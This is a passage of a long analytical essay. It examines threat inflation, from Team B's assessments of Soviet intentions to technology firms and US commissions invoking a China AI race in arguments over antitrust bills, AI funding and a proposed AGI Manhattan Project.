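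Powerbase counts 32 members of the Committee in Ronald Reagan's administration, including Reagan himself. It is harder to establish how much Team B contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave Americans a separate reason to spend more. Pipes also claimed that Team B influenced Carter. He told WGBH that Carter's administration first rejected Team B's findings, but that a panel under Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, reached similar conclusions within a couple of years. He said this led to Presidential Directive 59, Carter's order on nuclear strategy.

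### What Soviet officers said after the Cold War

From about 1990, the American analyst John Hines interviewed the people whose thinking Team B had tried to infer. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains records of conversations with 22 former Soviet officers, officials and analysts. They included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the General Staff's three-volume work on strategy; missile specialists; and staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

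Danilevich described a 1972 military exercise at which Brezhnev learned that a simulated American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry. Officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button authorising retaliation. Danilevich remembered that Brezhnev was pale and trembling, and repeatedly asked the defence minister to assure him that this was only an exercise. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same research, reports Danilevich's recollection that political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise up to 1990.

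Akhromeev said that by the early 1970s even the more conservative generals saw no real military use for nuclear weapons. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, also cite a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study, which found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. They report that nobody in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive one. If so, Team B was wrong to think that Communist rulers revealed their beliefs in what they told their own people.

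In the interviews, former officials gave another explanation for the size of the Soviet forces. They said that the arms industry often decided how much to build and kept factories running to satisfy the producers. At one point, the Soviet Union had twelve ICBM programmes in development. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence.

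Soviet plans were dangerous even though Soviet leaders feared nuclear war. General Gelii Batenin said that if the Soviet military had detected NATO preparing a nuclear launch, it would have wanted to strike first. Akhromeev doubted that this had been technically possible until very recently. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, believed the leadership would have entered one in some circumstances. Hines and his co-authors concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, but that American officials had come to underestimate the danger of a pre-emptive Soviet strike in a crisis.

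This testimony has weaknesses. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that some of the men were uneasy about tape recorders and that their colleagues sometimes sat in on the interviews. Hines adds that memory can be selective and self-serving, and he had no access to the relevant archives. Officers who had just lost the Cold War also had reason to present themselves as peaceful and to blame the arms industry. None of the 22 had belonged to Brezhnev's Politburo, and the story of his trembling hand comes from one general. But men from rival institutions agreed on the main points, and Soviet General Staff academy lectures from 1973 to 1975 also show little confidence in winning a nuclear war.

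### What Team B got right, and what its defenders say

Hines's findings support Team B on several points. The Soviet Union sought nuclear superiority, which many American analysts had doubted. It also rejected the idea that it should leave itself open to destruction, and it regarded the ability to fight a nuclear war as part of deterring one.

Team B mistakenly inferred from Soviet preparations for war that Soviet leaders expected to win. The same inference would have been wrong about the Americans. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans also included a pre-emptive strike if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack. Almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Pipes counted Directive 59 as a vindication, but they saw it as a plan to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack.

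Ten years after the exercise, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, Pipes pointed to an American official's remark that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes noted that the remark repudiated the doctrine of mutual assured destruction but attracted little attention. The remark is evidence that American thinking had moved towards Team B's, but not that Team B had been right about Soviet thinking. More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credited Team B with exposing mirror-imaging (assuming that adversaries think as Americans do) and other errors that still distort American assessments of adversaries. Mirror-imaging is a real error, but analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war as Americans did were closer to the truth than Team B was.

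Evidence from inside the Soviet system was slow to arrive. An Afghan colonel who had attended the General Staff academy passed the lectures to the American government in 1981, more than four years after Team B reported. Hines began his interviews about nine years later, after Reagan had left office, and finished the Pentagon study in 1995. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, first published the study in 2009, almost 33 years after Team B's report.

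## Antitrust and privacy lobbying by large technology firms, 2018 to 2022

To resist privacy rules and antitrust bills, which aim to limit monopoly power, large American technology firms began arguing in 2018 that such restrictions would help their Chinese rivals. Their claims about China concerned how its government treated its own companies, so they were much easier to check than Team B's account of Soviet thinking, which nobody outside the Soviet system could check for years. The firms were using this argument well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI regulation became a mainstream political issue.

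### Zuckerberg's testimony and his notes

On 10 April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to two Senate committees about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kinds of legislation would help. According to the Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg suggested simple explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. He said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors" and others who work under different rules.

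*US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, which favours tighter regulation of large technology firms, treats Zuckerberg's remark as a warning that consent requirements would put America behind. His position was milder. He accepted the need for consent, and a few minutes later he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would offer the face recognition controls in Europe's new privacy law worldwide, whatever Congress did. Facebook probably would not have volunteered to follow consent rules everywhere if it had expected to lose the market by doing so.

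Senator Dan Sullivan later asked whether Facebook was too powerful. Zuckerberg replied that Americans should be proud of its reach abroad, and called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", according to the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan's *Senator Sullivan* (2018). Sullivan then raised the possibility of breaking up companies of Facebook's size. Zuckerberg left his notes open on the table, and an Associated Press photographer captured the line "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) reported that the line was there in case someone asked about a breakup. Zuckerberg did not use it, and spoke instead about finding the right regulation.

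Facebook had prepared the argument as a defence of its size, though Zuckerberg may still have believed it. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* found the argument surprising because he had spent years courting the Chinese government, which blocked Facebook. He had lectured in Mandarin, and his company had reportedly developed censorship software to try to enter the Chinese market.

On face recognition, the evidence in 2018 partly supported him. Quartz counted three Chinese companies worth at least a billion dollars that worked only on face recognition, and no American equivalents. But Quartz attributed this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used their technology for public surveillance. Looser consent rules in the United States would not have given American firms a comparable government customer.

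In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the power of American technology companies should also realise that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". The same year Zuckerberg warned in a speech at Georgetown University that Chinese firms were exporting their vision of the internet. According to AI Now's timeline of the period, the race with China grew from an occasional talking point into an established position backed by organisations and budgets.

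### The American Edge Project

One of those organisations was the American Edge Project, which formed as a non-profit in December 2019. The *Washington Post* revealed its existence in May 2020, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group*. Its legal form allowed it to buy political advertising without naming all its donors. Facebook confirmed that it was "leading an effort to start this coalition". One person familiar with the plans called the group a "fake grass-roots" campaign and expected it to argue that strict rules for American technology giants would help competitors in China.

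American Edge's tax filing for the period to October 2020 shows a single donation of $4 million. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology firms, infers in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* that Facebook was the only funder. Facebook, renamed Meta in October 2021, gave American Edge $38 million over the group's first two fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The group received another $47.5 million in the next fiscal year from a source it did not have to disclose.

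In 2020, American Edge gave grants of between $7,500 and $25,000 to eight of its 24 member groups. The largest grant went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued in a report that the United States would stop being the leading economic and military power if its technology sector faltered. The institute disclosed the funding on the report's last page. Other recipients, including a group that otherwise wrote mostly about drug prices, wrote opinion articles or promoted American Edge's advertisements on Twitter. A member of Congress who heard the same warning from several organisations might reasonably have thought it was widely shared, without knowing that one company had paid for much of it.

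American Edge also commissioned five polls from the research company Ipsos. In one, 81 percent of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology. In a 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress, 59 percent favoured breaking up large technology companies. The two results are compatible, since someone can fear foreign technology and also want to break up Facebook. The campaign aimed to get politicians to think about China when they voted on monopolies. Kaufmann describes the same change of subject in the debate over Iraq.

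The advertising became more specific after the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills in June 2021. American Edge published a list of five ways it said the bills would let China win. In an August television advertisement, it showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked who would lead the future. The Tech Transparency Project objected that nothing suggested that regulating Facebook would help North Korea in the market. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2022) quotes a January 2022 advertisement that accused politicians of pushing laws to "empower Alibaba, Tik Tok and other Chinese companies". American Edge later campaigned against AI regulation too.

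### The former officials' letters

In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a paper on the national security risks of the House bills. The CCIA said, for example, that a bill requiring platforms to work with other services could force American firms to share data with foreign organisations, and that a bill limiting acquisitions would not bind foreign rivals. The concern about acquisitions was real, though the government already had other ways to stop foreign takeovers. In 2018 it blocked Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, from buying the American firm Qualcomm.

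On 15 September twelve former national security officials made a similar case in a letter to the leaders of both parties in the House. They included the former defence secretary Leon Panetta and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte. Axios, which obtained the letter, reported in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) that they wrote that China was creating and supporting "national champion" companies, and that bills aimed at American giants but not at Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba could impede innovation that kept America ahead. They asked Congress to study the security implications before proceeding. CCIA promoted the letter the same day on its Project DISCO blog, in *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021).

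A later *Politico* investigation, which AI Now cites, found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or had links with. Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, had led American Edge's advisory board on national security. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet relaying an advocacy group's research, reported in *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points* that Coats was an adviser to a law firm that had represented Google before the House antitrust subcommittee. Townsend's tie is a much better reason for suspicion than Coats's, since a large law firm has many clients.

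Townsend and Panetta wrote to Congress again in April 2022. Seven former officials signed this second letter (Clapper, Harman and colleagues, 2022), including three who had signed the first. Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, and two other former officials sent a separate letter that year. They were certain that China would "welcome" any federal action that weakened the American technology industry. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found from tax disclosures that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. O'Brien's letter did not mention this, and CCIA continued to cite him as though he were a neutral expert.

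Congress had reason to listen to a former national security adviser because he knew the intelligence on China and seemed to have nothing to gain. Readers who did not know about the money would have trusted his letter more than the same words from CCIA.

### How China treated its own technology firms

In their lobbying, the firms claimed that the Chinese government supported its own technology companies and left them unrestrained. The first claim was largely true, as China's face recognition industry shows. The second was doubtful by the end of 2020 and plainly wrong by autumn 2021.

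In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest listing in history. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer from which Ant had grown, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power by pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. In August 2021 China adopted the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to get separate consent before they process sensitive data such as a person's face. Three years earlier, Zuckerberg had told the Senate that American firms needed special consent for face recognition while Chinese firms worked under a different regime. The new law narrowed that difference considerably, at least on paper.

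Sandberg's prediction that Chinese companies would not be broken up was reasonable in 2019, but in the week of the officials' letter, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up Alipay. Axios pointed out that the letter did not mention China's campaign against its own technology companies, and Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution made a similar point, according to News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*. The officials accurately described Chinese support for national champions. But they could easily have known about the crackdown, and a reader who learned only about the support would have overestimated Chinese firms' advantage. The letter therefore inflated the threat by omission, as do the true avalanche stories in the Cato chapter.

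Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Trump, said in Fox Business' *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable* that breaking up American companies would benefit only China, "which has no antitrust laws". This was false, as China has had an anti-monopoly law since 2008. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in the AI race with China. By then China's own privacy law had been in force for ten months, while the United States had no general federal one.

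The crackdown has limits as evidence, however. AI Now reports that some analysts see it as the state reasserting control over private companies, using the threat of antitrust penalties to align their business plans with government policy. It also notes that the analysts who describe China's data laws do not assume officials will enforce them properly, and that government surveillance is well documented. Defenders of the officials' letter could add that the best-known cases concerned shopping and payments, and that Beijing could restrain those businesses while still supporting technologies it considered strategic.

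The Chinese government's actions against Ant and Alibaba showed that it would impose large losses on its most successful technology companies for reasons of its own. That counts against the idea that China never restrains an industry in which it competes with America. It does not show that China would slow AI development for safety, because the government was not acting out of fear of an accident with a new technology.

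### Scale or competition

The firms had a serious case that did not depend on exaggerating anything about China. Advanced research is expensive, and a company with large, secure profits can pay for projects that may earn nothing for years. The firms also faced real Chinese competition, with TikTok competing against Facebook for American users. The former officials warned that the House bills would "degrade critical R&D priorities" and let foreign competitors displace American leaders. If a smaller Google did less research and nobody else made up the difference, American restrictions might help Chinese firms even if the Chinese government was restricting them too.

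The bills' sponsors replied that competition also produces innovation. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that a lack of competition had led to a "very dangerous" decline in innovation, which was itself a threat to national security. A spokesperson for the subcommittee's senior Republican, Ken Buck, said that anti-competitive practices by Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were hurting competition in the United States and that the bills would increase it. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Biden also argued that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, told House leaders that the officials were asking them to treat monopolists as national champions, and the officials' recommendation was indeed close to the Chinese policy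 they complained of.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave some support to each side. The commission wrote in its final report that the cost of computing power was narrowing opportunities for AI start-ups, which suggests that scale mattered. But it also called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. That finding is better evidence for the sponsors than their own statements, because the commission wanted to beat China and its chair had run Google.

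The argument from scale also applied more to some bills than to others, and was strongest against proposals to split companies up. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the bill that came closest to passing, would not have split up any company. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* explains that it would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products and services. For example, Google could not have placed its own reviews above others in search results, and Apple would have had to allow other companies' payment systems. These rules might have reduced the firms' profits, and so their research budgets, but the firms would have stayed enormous. CCIA nevertheless called the House package "breakup bills" on its blog.

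### What happened to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Senate version of the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* on 18 October 2021, a month after the officials' letter. The bill had six sponsors from each party, including Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had better access to classified information about China than almost anyone else in Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in January 2022.

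Congress adjourned in December 2022 without a vote on the bill in the full Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had said he would hold one if the bill had 60 supporters, the number needed to overcome a filibuster. In July, Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022) reported that a *Washington Post* count had found fewer, and that other Democratic priorities, including a budget bill and protection for same-sex marriage, were taking up the remaining time. According to Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022), Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since the start of 2021.

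In August, CCIA's campaign against the bill, Don't Break What Works (2022), said that the bill would force American companies to share user data with businesses linked to the Chinese and Russian governments. After the bill failed, the campaign attributed the failure to bipartisan concerns about national security, privacy, content moderation and inflation. The campaign had an interest in saying that its arguments worked, but even by its own account, China was only part of one of four reasons.

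Fang's reporting also suggests that the firms tailored their arguments to the audience. They stressed national security and jobs to Republicans. They tried to reach Democrats by paying organisations representing black, Latino and LGBT people, which argued that the bills would lead to more hate speech. Lobbyists would have had less need for these other arguments if they had thought the China argument was enough to win.

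The record shows at most that the China argument may have helped the bill's opponents. After the letter of September 2021, half a dozen senators from each party still sponsored the bill, and the committee still approved it. But the officials had asked only for more study, and delay can defeat a bill that is short of time and votes. Opponents did not have to persuade most senators that the bill would help China, only give a few undecided ones a respectable reason to hold back. Showing that this happened would require identifying senators who would have supported the bill if nobody had mentioned China, and the published vote counts are not enough to identify them.

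The sponsors responded to the data-sharing objection in the next U.S. Congress with a version of the bill that withheld its protections from any business organised under Chinese law or controlled by the Chinese government. A later text from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley contains the same exclusion. The sponsors could not redraft the bill to answer the broader argument that any limit on large American firms helps China. Grassley, Klobuchar and four other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) on 10 June 2026.

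## Commissions, think tanks and defence contractors asking for public money

While the companies that fought the antitrust bills wanted Congress to leave them alone, other advocates used China to argue for public money. Two of the boldest requests came from commissions that Congress had created. An official commission looks more disinterested than a trade association, so it matters who sat on these two and what evidence they had.

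### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in its defence act for 2019 and told it to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). The commission was therefore likely to recommend more AI whatever China did. Its final report, more than 750 pages long, came out on 1 March 2021.

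Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* lists 13 other members, four of whom worked for companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud. Katharina McFarland, who had overseen weapons buying at the Pentagon, was a director of the defence contractor SAIC and advised Raytheon's missile division. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes and venture capital.

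Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected "hundreds of billions in federal spending" to follow. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* proposed doubling non-defence research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, according to Transformer. "We do need more money", Schmidt said, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

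Some of this money would probably have reached the commissioners' own companies. The research plan included a national infrastructure built partly from cloud computing, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell. The request for chip factories had a better justification, which did not depend on what China wanted from AI. A single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's most advanced chips, so a blockade could have cut off the supply.

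Schmidt's investments drew the most criticism. Five months after his appointment he invested in Beacon, a logistics start-up that uses AI, and he made several more such investments as chairman. CNBC, as relayed by Slashdot, found no sign that he had broken any rules and noted that Congress had designed the commission as a panel of industry participants. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon that Schmidt and his partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest*, 2022). She also pointed to $75 million in the Senate's defence bill for carrying out the commission's recommendations. That is less than 0.25% of the $32 billion a year the commission had asked for.

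The Tech Transparency Project found that Schmidt sought personal and business connections with China's AI industry while warning American policymakers about it. Someone with such connections might profit from American spending on AI but could lose from a complete break with China.

### What the NSCAI said about Chinese aims and safety

The commission was fairly careful in describing China's AI capability. It wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* acknowledged that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Five years after the report, American models were still ahead, but the decade the commission described would not end until about 2031.

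The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) came closest to the recklessness claim in a chapter on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for making such weapons safe and lawful. A few paragraphs later, it went further and judged that Russia and China "likely do not have" equivalent procedures. The main reason was that neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The commission wrote that both countries' procedures were secret, "if they exist at all".

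A government's secrecy about its procedures is weak evidence that it has none. According to the same chapter, the International Committee of the Red Cross listed only eight countries that had a system for reviewing the legality of new weapons and had shared the documents establishing it. NATO alone had 30 members in 2021, so most American allies were not on the list either.

The commission had better evidence about Russia, which had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. For China, it cited exports of armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The advertisement shows that a Chinese company was willing to sell such a weapon, but not how well anyone had tested it.

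The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because they distrusted China and Russia, saying that promises from either country would probably be "empty". The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticised them for concluding that the United States must race ahead instead. The commissioners also objected that governments had not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that nobody could check compliance without inspecting the other side's code. Both of these objections would have applied to any rival. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to improve its testing, and did not argue that Chinese carelessness excused American carelessness.

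### The NSCAI's case for talks with China

The commission also recommended asking Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify such a promise, but the commission thought it would still help, because a country that does not expect its rivals to automate nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own. This seems to conflict with its view that Chinese promises on autonomous weapons would be worthless. The two positions are compatible if China would gain from breaking a ban on autonomous weapons but not from raising the risk of an accidental nuclear war, which assumes that Chinese leaders fear such an accident.

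The commission's evidence was mixed. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make the nuclear promise, but Chinese experts had taken an active part in several unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI over the previous year. NSCAI saw this as "increasing evidence" that China was interested in formal talks, although China had resisted a regular dialogue on strategic security for nearly a decade.

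NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) called for two channels. In one, diplomats and scientists would work together on problems such as climate change and raise complaints about technology. In the other, security officials would discuss how each side tested and used autonomous weapons. The commission wanted the second channel kept separate so that other political disputes would not interrupt talks about how a war might start by accident.

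The NSCAI's warnings about accidental escalation echoed what arms control experts had told its representatives at a meeting in November 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. In this respect it differed from Team B, whose organisers chose members because they already held an alarming view of the Soviet Union.

### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

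The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reports to Congress every year on the security effects of trade with China. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) of its 2024 report, it asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The USCC sent the report to Patty Murray, the Senate's president pro tempore, and Speaker Johnson on 19 November, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024).

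Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company and major defence contractor. Helberg told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to want AGI first even if China is not trying to build it, but it is not evidence of a race.

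The commission's evidence of a race was thin. According to The Decoder, it described the two countries as "neck and neck" across emerging technologies but said the United States led in advanced AI models. It also said China had many state-led and seemingly private AI efforts under way. China had invested heavily in AI training and published more AI research articles than the United States. The same would be true of a country that wanted AI for its factories and hospitals.

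On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called its evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found nothing substantive in the report to show that China was racing to AGI, and thought that Chinese plans focused on industrial growth and regulation. He also pointed to technical errors, which he took as a sign that the commission lacked expertise in AI, and compared the report with warnings of the missile gap. The errors are a reason to trust the commission less on AI, but they are little evidence of what China is doing. The missile gap comparison is, if anything, too kind to the report, since Kennedy and Symington could cite official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers.

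When Axios asked Kuiken what the project would involve, he said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. In May 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans with a powerful model, The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, adding that Americans should assume this "at all times". A military planner might reasonably prepare for hidden Chinese progress, but a lack of evidence will never make someone who always assumes such progress doubt that there is a race, just as Team B did not let the lack of a Soviet submarine detector weaken its suspicions.

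The commission's next report, the *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, did little to fill the gap. Commissioners held six hearings for it, with 50 expert witnesses, on subjects such as Chinese manufacturing, space and energy. None of the hearings was mainly about AGI.

### Think tanks and their funders

After the NSCAI finished its work, Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). One of Schmidt's charitable funds pays for it, according to the privacy group EPIC. An SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "virtue signaling" and fear of missing out. The post dismissed domestic regulation, whereas the commission had mainly used its arguments about China to support spending. Schmidt also brought AI companies together with government buyers at an AI Expo in Washington in June 2025.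 Fortune (2025) described the event as a showcase for his view that AI, business and national defence belong together.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the research organisation RAND had a different funder, Coefficient Giving, the foundation that also funds Transformer. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, served on the NSCAI. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the 2022 export controls on chips to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The foundation doesn't sell chips or weapons, but it has close links with Anthropic, which favours tight controls.

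These two institutes are less consistent in what they publish on China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which allied democracies build AI quickly and deny chips to their rivals. Yet *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint Perry World House and RAND publication that RAND helped to commission, considers whether the race itself is the greatest danger. It includes Miles Brundage's essay "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster", which Rendall and colleagues cite.

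The House Select Committee on China, which is part of Congress and needs no outside funder, put its conclusion in the title of an April 2026 hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The evidence for theft concerned distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all documented large distillation campaigns, though they also lose business to cheap Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to the committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress (Chan 2026). Chinese laboratories had published innovations of their own that American researchers recognised as real. Even proof of large-scale theft would not show that China was seeking AGI or ignoring safety.

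### Altman, Wang and Palantir

In a 2017 pitch to intelligence officials, reported by the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman said that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. This was a much more specific claim than anything the NSCAI wrote. China did publish a national AI plan that year, but Chan describes it as a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services. The official who later called Altman's claim a sales pitch was giving an opinion about his motives, and Altman may have believed what he said. But researchers who have since looked for such a project in China have not found one. In 2024, the USCC asked Congress to create one in the United States.

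Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data and software to the Pentagon, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare "wins". The first claim depends heavily on whether spending includes private investment, where America was far ahead. Chan reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Wang could have been right if he meant only government spending.

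By the time Wang bought his newspaper advertisement about "the AI War" in January 2025, the government was friendly to him. In the letter behind the advertisement, he offered President Trump a five-point plan for winning. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became one of Trump's main AI officials, and Helberg became an under secretary of state.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. This leaves out the outcome that most of the evidence suggests, in which the United States and China both have capable AI and neither owns it. Palantir sells AI software to armed forces, so a government that believed him would have reason to buy more of that software.

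Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, far short of the fivefold rise the NSCAI had wanted.

The warnings may have helped bring about this spending, but the timing does not prove it. Scale AI had its deal more than two years before Wang's advertisement. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to buy. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, was himself already citing China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. AI improved so much between 2021 and 2024 that the Pentagon would probably have wanted more of it even if no company had mentioned China.

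Investors could profit from the race narrative without a government contract. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called "Situational Awareness", which urged a trillion-dollar build-up of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion according to Transformer, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. These investments are consistent with sincere belief in the essay's argument.

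### Is China racing to AGI?

Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology and care most about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots, cars and other machines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly told Transformer that Communist Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

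Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. These advisers think current methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Several prominent Chinese scientists believe that AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world, which would make a race to build ever larger language models pointless. These accounts are not fully independent, because Transformer's article quotes both Chan and Sheehan and draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

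The best evidence for this reading is that, according to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise advanced chips. A serious state project to build AGI by the methods American companies use would need enormous numbers of them in one place. Roland Inlow reasoned similarly in 1960 that a force of 500 Soviet missiles would have left visible traces. The argument is less conclusive here because nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, and Chinese laboratories have become good at achieving more with less of it.

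Low Chinese spending is weaker evidence that China does not badly want AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, far more than any Chinese company. But Chan attributes the gap partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital. China would also spend little if it badly wanted AGI but could not buy the chips.

Several facts count against the reading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions. Chinese companies depend on the government's goodwill, so the government is at least content to let them pursue AGI.

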